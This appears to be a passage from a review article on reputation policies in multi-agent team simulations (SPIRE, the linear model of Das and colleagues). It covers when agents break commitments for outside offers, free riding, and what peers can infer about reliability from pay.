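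- γ × IR if it keeps its commitment
- γ × IR − (1 − γ) if it defaults

The agent treats M₀ and the group reputation, GR, as the same in both cases, so they cancel when it compares the two. The term γ × IR cancels as well. What remains is a loss of β(1 − γ) in the next slot. The agent assumes that this loss will continue forever and multiplies it by δ/(1 − δ), as in SPIRE. It therefore defaults when

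offer value − task pay > β(1 − γ)δ/(1 − δ)

The agent's current reputation doesn't affect how much future pay it loses by defaulting, because pay falls linearly as reputation gets worse. Whatever the agent's record, a default lowers IR by 1 − γ compared with keeping the commitment, and each unit of reputation is worth β. Under the discount policy, however, the value of a unit depends on the agent's position on the S-shaped curve.

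An agent that uses the best cutoff therefore does as well as any agent that makes the one-step forecast, without needing to know either reputation. An agent also never has so little left to lose that it accepts every better offer, a problem Das and colleagues call dropping out. The result fails only if reputation becomes so poor that expected pay would be negative, since the agent assumes it can never earn less than zero. Das and colleagues say this does not happen at their settings.

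Reputation also affects the decision through task pay, because the rule uses the pay the agent would actually receive. When colleagues default, that pay falls and defaulting becomes more attractive, even if the agent's cutoff stays the same. Suppose an agent with a clean record has a cutoff of 0.45 and a task with a market value of 1. If its colleagues never default, the task pays 2, and the agent defaults only for offers above 2.45. If half of them default, the task pays 1, and the agent defaults for any offer above 1.45. In the standard experiments, offers follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, so the agent would accept about 21 percent of all offers in the reliable team and 31 percent in the unreliable one.

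### Allowing for recovery

The published cutoff has the same flaw as SPIRE's forecast, since it treats the loss as permanent. In the linear model it is easy to correct. Das and colleagues do not make this correction, but it follows directly from their rule for updating reputation. A default lowers IR by 1 − γ in the next slot, by γ(1 − γ) in the one after, by γ²(1 − γ) in the third, and so on. With each slot weighted by δ, the total loss is

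β(1 − γ) × (δ + γδ² + γ²δ³ + …) = β(1 − γ)δ/(1 − γδ)

The only change is in the denominator, where 1 − γδ replaces 1 − δ. The paper does not state the value of γ, so the following comparison assumes 0.9, with β at its usual 0.5:

| Time discount factor δ | Cutoff with a permanent loss | Cutoff with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

The correction hardly matters for impatient agents. As agents become more patient and δ approaches 1, the published cutoff grows without limit, while the corrected cutoff never exceeds β. Even the most patient agent cannot lose more than β through its own record.

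Both formulas also leave out the agent's effect on the group reputation. In a team of n agents, one default eventually costs each member α/n, so including this effect replaces β with β + α/n. With α at 2, the limit on the cutoff becomes 0.7 in a team of ten and 1.5 in a team of two. In a very small team, an agent loses more through the group's reputation than through its own. These limits are still slightly too high, because reputation does not affect an agent's income in slots where it takes an outside offer.

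### Learning the cost from pay alone

An agent can calculate its cutoff only if it knows β, γ and how its team works. Das and colleagues argue that designers often will not know these when they build an agent and cannot simulate every team it might join. Das and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm that learns the cost of a default from the agent's own income.

The agent keeps two running estimates of how much it earns over five time slots, one for the slots after a default and one for the slots after a kept commitment. In every slot it does the following:

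1. It looks back at what it did five slots ago.
2. It adds up what it has earned since then.
3. It updates the estimate for that action, using a learning rate of 0.02. In the usual form of such an update, the estimate moves 2 percent of the way toward the new total.
4. It compares the current offer with the task and defaults if the extra value exceeds the estimated cost of defaulting.

The agent sometimes does the opposite of what its estimates recommend, so that it keeps learning about both actions. It does this with probability 1/t^0.3 in slot t, which is about 25 percent in slot 100 and 6 percent in slot 10,000.

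The decision rule printed in the paper has a sign the wrong way round. It tells the agent to default if the estimate after a default, minus the estimate after a kept commitment, is less than the extra value of the offer. Defaults normally reduce later income, so this difference is negative, and the agent would accept offers worth less than its task. The more a default hurt it, the more readily it would default. The correct comparison subtracts in the other order:

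default if (estimate after keeping − estimate after defaulting) < offer value − task pay

This matches the paper's text. The mistake is probably only in the printed rule, because the results would be hard to explain if the agents had followed it. They would have turned down better offers only when exploring, but some learners turned down about a third of them.

The five-slot look-back is a compromise. If γ is 0.9, only about 41 percent of the loss from a default appears in the first five slots, so the agent underestimates the loss. A longer look-back would capture more of it but also more random variation in tasks and offers. Even over five slots, chance typically moves an agent's total income by about 3, judging from the published settings, while a default in a team of ten lowers it by at most 0.7. Das and colleagues chose the look-back and the learning rate after extensive trials.

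The first experiment placed a single learner among colleagues with fixed cutoffs. The baseline for comparison is the highest income that an agent with a fixed cutoff of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 earned in the learner's place. Incomes are averages per time slot, with a margin of error of 0.02. The default rate is the share of better-paying offers that the learner accepted.

| Team size | Colleagues' cutoff | Best income with a fixed cutoff | Learner's income | Learner's default rate |
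|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.99 | 1.97 | 84% |
| 10 | 2 | 2.26 | 2.25 | 81% |
| 10 | 3 | 2.34 | 2.34 | 84% |
| 2 | 0 | 2.06 | 2.05 | 71% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.22 | 2.21 | 69% |
| 2 | 3 | 2.26 | 2.25 | 67% |

The learner's income was always within the margin of error of the income from the best fixed cutoff. But income is not a sensitive measure of how closely their behavior matched. When nine colleagues used a cutoff of 2, the best fixed agent accepted 65 percent of the better-paying offers and the learner accepted 81 percent, yet they earned almost the same.

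The default rates show more clearly what the agent learned. They vary much more with team size than with the colleagues' cutoff, as they should if the cost of a default is close to β + α/n. In teams of ten, the learner's rate was about halfway between those of agents with cutoffs of 0 and 1, which suggests a cutoff of around 0.5. The rate in teams of two suggests a cutoff near 1. Both cutoffs are a little below their respective limits of 0.7 and 1.5, as expected for an agent that spends some time on outside offers. The match is approximate because exploration also affects the rates.

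### When everyone is learning

The algorithm did much worse when all the agents used it. Ten learners earned an average of 1.98 in the last 2,000 slots of a 10,000-slot run, about what ten agents earn if they accept every offer that pays more than their task. Two learners earned 2.14 and accepted about 69 percent of the better-paying offers.

Das and colleagues expected a constant learning rate to help because it lets an agent forget how its colleagues used to behave, whereas a rate that shrinks over time, such as 1/t, gives old and new experience equal weight. The ten learners defaulted on 87 percent of opportunities with the constant rate, compared with 98 percent with the shrinking rate, but they earned the same. The researchers suggest that estimates varied too much between agents for the team to settle on a better default rate. They think two learners did better because they varied less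 from each other.

Incentives may also explain why agents default more in the larger team. A default costs the whole team 2.5. The agent responsible bears 1.5 of that (60 percent) in a team of two, but only 0.7 (28 percent) in a team of ten, where its colleagues bear the rest. Because of this free-rider problem, even agents that learned their own costs perfectly would default more in the larger team. Comparing two learners with ten cannot separate this effect from inaccurate learning, because both get worse as the team grows.

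In a further experiment, five agents started with a cutoff of 2 and switched to learning one after another, the first at the start of the run and the others at intervals of 2,000 slots. By the end of the 12,000 slots, all five accepted 77 to 79 percent of the better-paying offers and earned between 2.05 and 2.08. Their acceptance rate fits the earlier pattern, falling between the rates for two learners and for ten. The late starters caught up because the constant learning rate let every agent adjust to the team's current behavior. In similar experiments with a shrinking learning rate, agents defaulted more. Das and colleagues explain that a learner profits from defaulting early on, while the other agents are still loyal.

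## What the team simulations found

In most of the SPIRE experiments, the researchers fixed how each agent made its decisions, so the agents did not have to learn how much income a default would lose them. The researchers then changed the agents' conditions and recorded how often they defaulted and how much they earned. The fullest results come from the 2002 experiments by Grosz and colleagues, who tested the ranking policy and the discount policy under the same working conditions.

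### The 2002 experiments

Each run followed 60 agents through 52 weeks, with 40 time slots in each week. The team had 50 tasks in every slot, each worth between 5 and 100, so ten agents were free to act as replacements. Together, the agents received 600 outside offers a week, equal to 30 percent of the number of tasks. On average, an offer was worth 95 more than a task. Grosz and colleagues ran each setting 30 times with different random tasks and offers, then averaged the results.

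Grosz and colleagues measured income in two ways. Individual income counts everything an agent earns, while team task income excludes outside offers and so shows how well the team gets its own work done. On both scales, 1.0 is roughly what the assigned tasks would bring in if no agent defaulted. The incomes appear only in graphs, so most of the findings on income are about whether it rose or fell, not by exactly how much.

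### Why some defaulting beats none

As in the backup example, a covered default usually left the members better off in total. If the 2002 experiments used the group costs of 1999, a covered default cost a team of 60 about 102, while the average outside offer brought in 147.5. The members together gained about 46 from an average covered default. They lost about 217 from an average uncovered default, because the task went undone and the group cost was three times as high. Defaulting at random would leave the members better off in total as long as fewer than about 17 percent of defaults were uncovered.

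Agents that refuse every offer give up these gains, and agents that accept too many use up the replacements. Grosz and colleagues tried to balance the two when they set δ to 0.4 under the ranking policy and 0.85 under the discount policy. They varied the weight on brownie points along with δ. Individual income was highest with a weight of 0.1 under the ranking policy and 0 under the discount policy.

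The discount policy favored more cautious agents because each default also caused some pay to be withheld. Under the published formulas, a covered default by an agent with a clean record reduces pay by about 30 through the agent's own score and about 25 through the group's. That turns the average gain of 46 into a loss of about 9. Only offers worth more than about 157 still leave the members better off, and about 40 percent of offers are worth that much.

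Brownie points did not raise income under the discount policy. Grosz and colleagues suspect that agents under this policy could forecast their losses well enough without the points, but they did not test this explanation.

The best settings also depend on the conditions. In the 1999 simulations by Sullivan and colleagues, a δ of 0.4 led to particularly low incomes, and agents did better with each increase up to 0.8, the highest value tested. Those teams received two and a half times as many offers for each task, so careless agents ran out of replacements much sooner. Glass and Grosz, however, found that when work was scarce, with few tasks per slot, a team's total income was highest when agents put no weight on brownie points.

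A moderate amount of defaulting was also best in the linear model, where Das and colleagues gave every member of a team the same cutoff. Team task income kept rising as the cutoff increased, but individual income peaked and then fell. They estimated from the peak that a default costs the group about 2.

### Ranking compared with the discount policy

Grosz and colleagues expected team task income and individual income to both be higher under the discount policy than under the ranking policy, because agents could forecast their pay more accurately. The discount policy did lead to fewer defaults and higher team task income, but individual income was somewhat higher under the ranking policy.

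Part of the difference in individual income arises because the simulation discards the pay withheld under the discount policy. If every agent had one covered default a week, each would lose about 67 a week, or nearly 4 percent of its task pay. A real team could return the money to its agents in equal shares. Each agent would then get back only a sixtieth of what it lost through its own default, so the deterrent would be almost as strong.

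The ranking experiments also left out the loss from a poor group reputation, and Grosz and colleagues say that a full comparison would need to include that loss under both policies. The discount policy led in team task income and the ranking policy led in individual income, but the first result is better evidence for its policy than the second.

### When more offers arrive

The policies differed most when agents received many offers. Grosz and colleagues varied the number of offers from 10 to 75 percent of the number of tasks. The table shows the share of offers that arrived when no replacement was available.

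| Offers as a share of tasks | No replacement, ranking policy | No replacement, discount policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 20% | 0.91% | 0.94% |
| 30% | 5.15% | 1.98% |
| 50% | 25.45% | 3.79% |
| 75% | 47.81% | 5.56% |

At the highest rate, a slot had about 37 offers and ten idle agents. Under the ranking policy, nearly half the offers came when no replacement was free, so agents must have accepted roughly half of the offers that came while someone was still free. They became more careful only after no replacements were left.

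Under the discount policy, an agent's pay cut depends on how many times it defaults, regardless of how many offers it receives. An agent with 25 offers a week therefore has to refuse a larger share of them than an agent with ten, or its pay drops steeply. Agents under this policy also take into account the defaults they have already made that week, which agents under the ranking policy ignore.

This difference affected incomes. Under the ranking policy, individual income rose until offers reached 30 percent of tasks and was lower at 50 and 75 percent, where group costs outweighed the extra earnings. Under the discount policy, individual income rose slightly over the whole range. Team task income fell under both policies, though less under the discount policy. A team that cannot predict how many offers its members will get has good reason to prefer a penalty that depends on the number of defaults.

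### When the team has more work

Grosz and colleagues also varied the share of agents with a task in each slot, from a third to all of them, while keeping the share of tasks affected by reputation at 30 percent. Agents defaulted less as the team got busier, mainly because reputation affected a larger number of tasks, so they expected to lose more by defaulting. The scarcity of replacements mattered less. Under the ranking policy, a replacement was always free until two thirds of the agents had work, and was unavailable for only 5 percent of offers when five sixths did.

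Individual income fell as the team got busier. When replacements are plentiful, nearly every covered default brings in more than it costs, so agents that became more careful gave up profitable offers. Team task income rose at first because fewer defaults meant lower group costs. It dropped when every agent had a task in every slot, because no agent was free to cover a default.

In the 1999 experiments, by contrast, agents accepted a gradually larger share of offers as the workload grew, except at the very highest workload. This happened because Sullivan and colleagues always assigned ten tasks per agent by rank, however many tasks the team had. These were the most valuable tasks available, and they became more alike in value when there were more to choose from. With four tasks per slot for twelve agents, the top agent's ten ranked tasks would be worth roughly 680 more than the bottom agent's.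 With twelve tasks per slot, the gap would be only about 200. If a team assigns a fixed number of tasks by rank, the penalty therefore weakens as the team takes on more work.

### Free riders in mixed teams

The results so far come from teams whose members all decide in the same way. In a mixed team, a less responsible agent can gain as a free rider, because its colleagues keep the group costs low for everyone.

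Sullivan and colleagues first tested this in 2000, in the simulations where less patient agents entered a cycle of increasing defaults at the bottom of the ranking. The team had 60 agents and a high rate of offers. Some agents had a δ of 0.95 and almost never defaulted. The rest had a δ of 0.8 and defaulted more as their share of the team shrank, but they still earned more than the patient agents.

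The size of the penalty helps explain why. An agent that falls from the top of the ranking to the bottom loses about 250 a week from ranked tasks. After the agent pays its share of the group cost, each covered default earns it an average of about 93 more than the dropped task would have. Three extra defaults a week therefore make up for the loss, and these agents received about 25 offers a week.

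This contest was uneven, because agents in a team made up entirely of agents with a δ of 0.8 also earned more individually than those in a team made up entirely of the more patient agents. The patient agents lost money by refusing good offers as well as by paying for other agents' defaults.

Sullivan and colleagues had some evidence that free riding would disappear with fewer offers. They cut offers to 10 percent of tasks in a team where eleven twelfths of the agents used brownie points. The agents without brownie points then earned 0.935 on the normalized scale, compared with 0.950 for the others. Grosz and colleagues followed this up in 2002 with the lower offer rate of 30 percent. They gave the responsible agents the settings that had worked best in uniform teams, and made the rest slightly less responsible in one of three ways:

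- under the ranking policy, no brownie points instead of a weight of 0.1
- under the ranking policy, a δ of 0.3 instead of 0.4
- under the discount policy, a δ of 0.75 instead of 0.85

In all three experiments, less responsible agents in mixed teams earned slightly more than their colleagues. Individual incomes were lower in a team of only less responsible agents than in a team of responsible ones, and both kinds of agent earned more as the share of responsible agents increased. Grosz and colleagues concluded that the 2000 result had been misleading because they had chosen the agents' settings for a high offer rate. When they lowered the rate, the settings of the more responsible agents happened to suit the new conditions better.

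The less responsible agents in the 2002 simulations did not get trapped at the bottom of the ranking, because their colleagues also defaulted fairly often and the two kinds of agent stayed mixed. Under the ranking policy, an agent with additional responsible colleagues would fall further in the ranking if it defaulted, but a replacement was also more likely to be available. These effects opposed each other, so default rates changed little. Under the discount policy, additional responsible colleagues improved the group's reputation, which raised the pay for team tasks, and all agents defaulted somewhat less.

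Free riding has not always appeared in other simulations. Grosz and colleagues cite work by Hogg and Jennings in which agents gave some weight to their teammates' gains, and moderately social agents did better even alongside purely selfish ones.

Das and colleagues found free riding again in the linear model. They mixed agents with a cutoff of 1.0, who defaulted often, with agents whose cutoff was 4.5, who rarely did. They chose these values because uniform teams of either kind earned about the same, though the higher cutoff did slightly better. In every mixture, the agents with the lower cutoff earned more. A single agent with a cutoff of 1.0 among 39 responsible colleagues earned 2.405 per slot. With a cutoff of 0, it earned 2.411, not significantly more. The model's formulas give its colleagues an income of about 2.13.

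### Calculating the incentive to free ride

The linear model makes it possible to calculate where an agent's interest parts from its team's. Das and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it follows from their formulas. With α and β as the weights of group and individual reputation, one default in a team of n agents eventually reduces pay by:

- β + α/n for the agent that defaults
- β + α for all members together

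Agents lose this pay only in slots where they do team tasks, so the calculation multiplies each sum by the share of such slots. This gives the best cutoff for the agent alone in one case and for the team in the other.

The next table uses the published values, α = 2 and β = 0.5. The shares of tasks done, about 70 to 90 percent, come from the model's distributions of tasks and offers. For single agents in the teams of two and ten, Das and colleagues tested only whole-number cutoffs.

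| Whose income counts | Calculated best cutoff | Best cutoff in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| One agent in a team of 40 | 0.4 | 0 and 1 almost equal |
| One agent in a team of 10 | 0.5 | 0 or 1, depending on colleagues |
| One agent in a team of 2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| All members, in a team of any size | 2.2 | about 2 |

The agreement is close, and it explains a puzzling detail in the published results. In teams of ten, the best cutoff for a single agent was 0 when its colleagues used 0, 1 when they used 2, and 0 again when they used 3. If the true optimum is about 0.5, then 0 and 1 are about equally far from it, and small random differences can determine which one does better.

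In a team of 40, an agent that knows its costs exactly will therefore use a cutoff of about 0.4, while the team would do best if everyone used 2.2. To close this gap through individual reputation alone, a designer would have to raise β until an agent lost as much from its own default as the whole team does.

### Are the gains too small to matter?

Grosz and colleagues accept that both policies allow free riding but argue that the gains are too small to tempt agent designers. They appeal to the concept of an epsilon-equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than some small amount, epsilon, by changing its strategy. On this view, designers should choose the settings that work best when everyone uses them and ignore the slight advantage of choosing others. They add that the small individual gains came with much lower team task income.

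The linear model gives an idea of the sums involved. Its formulas reproduce the simulated incomes of the lone free riders to within about 0.01, and they give these results for a team of 40:

| Cutoffs in the team | Income of the agent in question |
|---|---|
| Everyone uses 2 | 2.19 |
| The agent uses 0.4, everyone else uses 2 | 2.29 |
| Everyone uses 0.4 | about 2.05 |

A lone free rider gains between 4 and 5 percent, but if all its colleagues follow, everyone ends up about 6 percent worse off than before. A single designer who builds the whole team has no reason to start this. Separate owners do, because each keeps the gain from its own agent, while the fall in team task income, which Grosz and colleagues count against free riding, is borne mostly by the other owners.

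The gains in SPIRE may also have been small because the free riders lowered δ only from 0.4 to 0.3 or from 0.85 to 0.75, which changes an agent's behavior very little. The published settings suggest that an agent that lowered δ further would have done much better, at least while it was the only one doing so.

Under the discount policy, an agent that gets ten offers a week and accepts them all would earn more than 2,100 a week, leaving aside its shares of its colleagues' defaults and the group factor. If it took only its two best offers, it would earn about 1,870. Accepting all ten would raise its score so high that it earned almost nothing on its affected tasks, but the policy can withhold at most about 525 a week, and the ten offers together bring in about 950 more than the dropped tasks. One such agent in a team of 60 would hardly affect the supply of replacements.

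SPIRE's agents would not find this strategy, because they consider one offer at a time and stop when the next default looks too expensive. A designer could find it with the arithmetic above. Agents that learn from their pay can also drift toward frequent defaulting without a designer choosing it, as the learners in the linear model did.

Grosz and colleagues attribute the problem to the equal sharing of group costs. They say this means less responsible agents should always do better in a mixed team whose other members use the best settings for a uniform team. They suspected that charging the defaulting agent a larger share would help responsible agents, and they planned to test this. Their case for ignoring free riders is reasonable when one organization builds all the agents and the possible deviations are small, but it is weak when the agents have different owners, which is where a reputation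 policy would be most useful.

### What the simulations assume

Agents in these experiments could not leave, so those with bad records stayed and received lower pay. The agents in the 2002 experiments also behaved as if the team would last forever. To test the effect of this, Glass and Grosz compared teams of twelve agents that knew their work would end after 52 weeks with teams that did not know. Default rates were similar until about week 41, then rose steeply in the teams that knew the end date. By the last week, the rate in those teams was nearly three times as high as in the others.

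The scheduler had a complete and accurate record of every default, and agents could not dispute it. All defaults were deliberate, so the team never had to distinguish an agent that left for a better offer from one that tried to do its task and failed. Glass and Grosz describe the scheduler as "omniscient" and say they used a central one only for convenience. Real teams would often negotiate their schedules, but Glass and Grosz did not expect this difference to affect the results. However, the scheduler also kept the scores, so a team without one would need another way to collect them and agree on how they should affect pay.

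Every agent could do every task and was available in every slot, so any idle agent could replace any other. This made covered defaults much more common than they would be among specialists. If only one member of a team can restore deleted files, the team may have ten idle agents and still no replacement. For such tasks, the results for a fully busy team are a better guide than the standard results. Each task also took one agent and one slot, so no default could interrupt a long job or delay colleagues waiting for its result.

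The agents did not adapt to particular colleagues, so a responsible agent could not refuse to work with a free rider or start defaulting in return. Grosz and colleagues also found that the best δ and brownie-point weight vary with the workload and the number of offers, so an agent would need new settings whenever its team's conditions changed.

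## What others can infer from an agent's income

Agents in the SPIRE simulations could not see one another's pay, so none could avoid a colleague for earning little. In a more open system, an agent choosing a partner might know what each candidate earned last week but not how often it defaulted. How much the agent can infer about defaults from low pay depends on how often a default leads to low pay, and even more on how often pay is low for other reasons.

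### One low payslip

Suppose 80 percent of agents are reliable and default in 5 percent of weeks, while the other 20 percent are unreliable and default in 40 percent of weeks. Pay is low in 90 percent of weeks with a default and in 20 percent of weeks without one. A peer that knows only these rates should put the probability that a given agent is unreliable at 20 percent.

An unreliable agent then has low pay in 48 percent of weeks (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20), and a reliable one in 23.5 percent (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20). By Bayes' rule, the probability that an agent with one low payslip is unreliable is

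(0.20 × 0.48) / (0.20 × 0.48 + 0.80 × 0.235) = 0.34

About two thirds of the agents with a low payslip are therefore reliable. If the peer had seen the agent default, the probability that the agent is unreliable would be 67 percent. An unreliable agent is eight times as likely as a reliable one to default, but only about twice as likely to have a low payslip. Three independent low payslips would be about as strong evidence of unreliability as one observed default.

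Normal pay is better evidence. It lowers the probability from 20 percent to 14.5 percent, compared with 13.6 percent after a week that the peer knows was free of defaults.

All of the gap between 34 and 67 percent comes from low pay that has nothing to do with defaults:

| Chance of low pay in a week without a default | Probability that an agent with one low payslip is unreliable |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
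| 5% | 51% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 20% | 34% |
| 50% | 24% |

A stricter penalty would hardly help the peer judge whether an agent is unreliable. If every default led to low pay, instead of 90 percent of them, the probability that an agent with one low payslip is unreliable would rise only from 34 to 35 percent. The share of unreliable agents matters much more. If only 5 percent of agents are unreliable, one low payslip raises that probability to 10 percent.

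### What else lowers pay

Random variation in pay can hide a habit of defaulting for a long time. Under SPIRE's discount policy, an agent that makes one covered default every week earns about 96 less per week from team tasks than one that never defaults, including the lost pay for the dropped task. But weekly task pay typically varies by about 165 by chance, so a peer would need about twelve weeks of payslips before the difference in average pay was twice the usual random error.

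The pay rule determines whether low-value tasks are bad luck or evidence of broken commitments. Under the discount policy they are bad luck, so the peer should compare an agent's pay with the value of the tasks it did. Under the ranking policy they are the penalty, and the same comparison would hide it. Grosz and colleagues avoided this mistake when they measured incomes in mixed teams. They divided each agent's income by the average for the whole team, because dividing by the value of the agent's own tasks would have made the less responsible agents look better off than they were. Low pay under the ranking policy still shows only that an agent's record is worse than its colleagues' records, which may all be good.

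Low skill also lowers an agent's income, even if the agent never breaks a commitment. An agent that can only refill printers will probably earn less than one that can restore deleted files. Unless all agents have the same skills, as they did in SPIRE, a peer judging reliability by income would have to compare agents of similar ability.

An agent's income can depend more on its team's reputation than on its own, as it does in the linear model of Das and colleagues. A teammate can correct for the team's effect, because the group reputation lowers every member's pay by the same amount. An outsider comparing agents from different teams can do this only if it knows how reliable each team is.

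A detailed payslip would remove most of this uncertainty. Suppose a colleague under the discount policy sees that an agent received 52 for a task worth 80, and works out from its own pay that the group factor is 0.95. Dividing 52 by 80 and then by 0.95 gives an individual factor of about 0.68, which corresponds to a reputation score of about 4. The colleague then knows the agent's score almost exactly, so sharing detailed payslips would reveal nearly as much about reputation as publishing the scores.

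Total income alone can completely mislead a peer about an agent's reliability, because an agent that defaults also earns money from outside offers. Under the discount policy, an agent that takes one average offer a week ends up about 49 better off, even after its pay cut and its share of the group cost. In the mixed SPIRE teams, less responsible agents earned slightly more than their colleagues, so a low total income in such a team is weak evidence that an agent is reliable.

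### Counting one default several times

Several low payslips in a row can be weaker evidence than they look, because they may all come from one default. SPIRE's reputation scores fade gradually, so an agent's pay can stay low after its behavior has improved. Under the discount policy, an agent that makes five covered defaults in one week and then stops loses about 254 the next week, 68 the week after and 23 in the third.

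The earlier example assumed that pay depends only on what the agent did that week. Suppose instead that a default affects pay for four weeks. Pay is low 90 percent of the time if the agent defaulted in that week or any of the three before it, and 20 percent of the time otherwise. The other figures stay the same.

| What the peer knows | Probability that the agent is unreliable |
|---|---|
| One low payslip | 38% |
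| Four low payslips in a row, each counted as new evidence | 90% |
| Four low payslips in a row, allowing for the overlap | 68% |
| The actual record, if it is one default and then three clean weeks | 34% |

The third row accounts for every pattern of defaults that could have affected the four payslips. A peer that counts each payslip separately becomes nearly certain that the agent is unreliable. If it had seen the actual record, it would have found three weeks without a default and been much less worried. It can't infer those weeks from the low pay, which would have been just as likely if the agent had gone on defaulting.

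A peer that knows how long defaults affect pay can avoid counting one default twice by using only payslips at least four weeks apart, since no single default can affect two of them. If three colleagues each think badly of an agent because of the same payslip, the peer should also count their opinions as one piece of evidence.

### Judging members by a shared result

Sometimes agents cannot see individual pay and know only how well their joint work turned out. Klos and La Poutré (2004), in *Decentralized reputation-based trust for assessing agent reliability under aggregate feedback*, simulated this problem with 50 agents arranged in a ring. Each agent had to report the value, 0 or 1, of certain nearby features of its environment. It could observe some of these features itself, with a chance of error, and ask the agents it was connected to about the rest. Its payoff was the share of values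 it reported correctly, but it never learned which ones were right.

Each agent kept a running count of correct and incorrect answers for every informant and every feature. Because it did not know who had been right, it divided the credit according to its payoff. Suppose it reported three values and got two right, for a payoff of 0.67. It then credited every informant whose answer it had used with 0.67 of a correct answer and 0.33 of an incorrect one, including the informant responsible for the mistake. An informant whose answer it had rejected got the reverse, even if that answer was right. The agent's trust in an informant was

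(correct + 1) / (correct + incorrect + 2)

This starts at one half and moves toward the informant's average credit. With three values to report, a right answer raises the payoff by a third compared with a wrong one. With ten values, the increase would be only a tenth, so it would take much longer to tell good informants from bad ones.

The method still worked well in small neighborhoods. Agents that could observe only one of their three features and had no connections got about 67 percent right, the most they could expect when guessing the other two. With connections to the neighbors on both sides, they got about 95 percent right. They were less accurate when they had more connections or could observe the neighboring features themselves, because more of the answers then conflicted. Accuracy fell sharply when agents passed on their latest conclusions instead of their original observations,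 because an informant whose answers kept changing was much harder to assess.

Klos and La Poutré's agents were cooperative and truthful, and gave wrong answers only because they had observed badly, so the results concern competence. An agent that defaults for a better offer, by contrast, may be able to do the task and may choose to default when it thinks nobody will notice. A peer that judges teammates by the team's income would still face the same difficulty of dividing credit for a shared payoff.

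### How a chance loss can repeat itself

If the peer acts on its opinion by offering less work to agents with low pay, it further lowers the income it is judging them by. Suppose that for every 10 an agent's income falls short in one week, its peers offer it work worth 8 less the next. A chance loss of 100 then leads to further losses of 80, 64, 51 and so on, for a total of 500 including the first loss. If the peers withheld 10 or more for every 10, the agent would never recover, even if it had never broken a commitment.

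Suppose, in the first example, that a default still affects pay only in the week it happens, but that peers give an agent less work after a low payslip. If the agent doesn't default the next week, its chance of low pay that week is now 60 percent instead of 20. A reliable agent then has low pay in about 38 percent of weeks, up from 23.5 percent, and a spell of low pay lasts 2.6 weeks on average, twice as long as before.

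A second low payslip in a row is now almost no evidence that the agent is unreliable. It is only about 1.2 times as likely from an unreliable agent as from a reliable one, because cautious peers were already withholding work, which would often have lowered the agent's pay anyway. The probability that the agent is unreliable should rise from 34 to 37 percent. A peer that ignores the effect of its own caution will raise it to 51 percent and may withhold still more work.

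A peer that avoids an agent also can't find out that it misjudged that agent. Maoujoud and Rens (2020), in *Reputation-driven Decision-making in Networks of Stochastic Agents*, describe an extreme version of this in a model where agents use Bayes' rule to predict what others will do. If an agent assumes that each response leads to a fixed result, and another agent refuses its offer of a trade, it concludes that the other will never accept. Later evidence can't change this belief, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability, which is now zero.

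Maoujoud and Rens prevent this by adding a small number to every probability so that none reaches zero. The same precaution would help an agent that judges its peers by their pay, but only if it still occasionally deals with low-paid peers. Otherwise its only new evidence about them will be their pay, which its own withdrawal has helped to lower. Watching others is not always a substitute, because agents in the model failed to learn in situations where they were not main participants.

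An agent that loses income by chance can also become less reliable, because low pay makes outside offers more tempting, as it did at the bottom of SPIRE's ranking. If peers cut the agent's pay further because they distrust it, they may cause the defaults they expected.

Sociologists have studied the same process among people. Robert Merton described how past success in academic life brings further success, which he called the Matthew effect. *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games* explains how reputation can similarly enlarge small or accidental differences, making results more unequal and harder to predict. It cites experiments by Frey and van de Rijt, who found that reputation produced such growing advantages in buyer–seller markets.

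### Wages and what employers believe

Low pay is more informative if the people setting it know something about the agent. Suppose several firms compete for an agent that would bring in 100 a week if it is reliable and 60 if it is not. If they think there is a 20 percent chance that it is unreliable, they will bid its wage up to about 92. If they see it default and raise their estimate to 67 percent, they will bid only about 73. An outsider who knows the two values can use the wage to work out how likely the firms think it is that the agent is unreliable.

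An outsider that sees an agent's lower wage learns what employers think of the agent, but not the facts behind their opinion. If the outsider already saw the default that lowered the wage, the wage gives it no further reason to distrust the agent. And if each firm relied on the wage the previous firm paid, a mistake by the first could still affect the agent in later jobs.

Barach and Horton (2020), in *How Do Employers Use Compensation History?*, tested how much employers rely on past wages. They make the usual economic argument that in a competitive market, a worker's recent wage in a similar job is close to what their labor is worth. They also cite a survey in which half of American workers said their current employer had learned what their last job paid.

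The experiment took place in late 2014 on a website where employers hire people for remote work such as programming, data entry and graphic design. Over 14 days, the site randomly divided employers who posted a job into two groups. It showed the 2,948 employers in the control group the hourly wage an applicant had earned in each past job on the site, and hid those wages from the 2,974 in the treatment group. Both groups could see applicants' past jobs, hours and feedback ratings.

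Employers without the wage information looked at about 7 percent more applicants and questioned about 13 percent more. They were also slightly more likely to hire someone (43 percent compared with 40 percent). The people they hired had earned an average of $9.00 an hour in the past, 13 percent less than the $10.33 in the control group. Barach and Horton suggest that employers who couldn't see past wages assumed applicants were closer to average, so those asking for less looked like bargains.

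Workers with low past pay therefore did better when employers could not see it. Barach and Horton found no sign that hiding past pay led to worse work. In private ratings from 1 to 10, employers gave the work an average of 8.91 when they could not see past wages and 8.79 when they could. The estimates were imprecise, though, and many jobs had no rating because the employer never hired anyone or left no feedback.

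The experiment provides little evidence on whether low pay is a sign of broken promises. Employers in both groups could see ratings from previous jobs, and the people they hired had almost the same average rating, 4.72 with wage information and 4.71 without. Employers who could not see past wages mainly lost information about price and ability. But the result supports the concern about feedback, because it shows that visible past pay can direct work toward people who already earn more.

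The workers did not know that some employers could not see their past wages. If everyone had known, applicants might have asked for different wages, although Barach and Horton's model suggests that the changes would have been very small.

### Money as a record of past conduct

Some economists argue that money exists to show how people have behaved. Kocherlakota (1998), in *The Technological Role of Fiat Money*, imagines that John has apples and wants bananas, while Paul wants apples but has no bananas. John gives Paul the apples for money, then uses the money to buy bananas from George. Kocherlakota describes the apples as a gift, and George can tell from the money that John has made this gift and deserves one in return.

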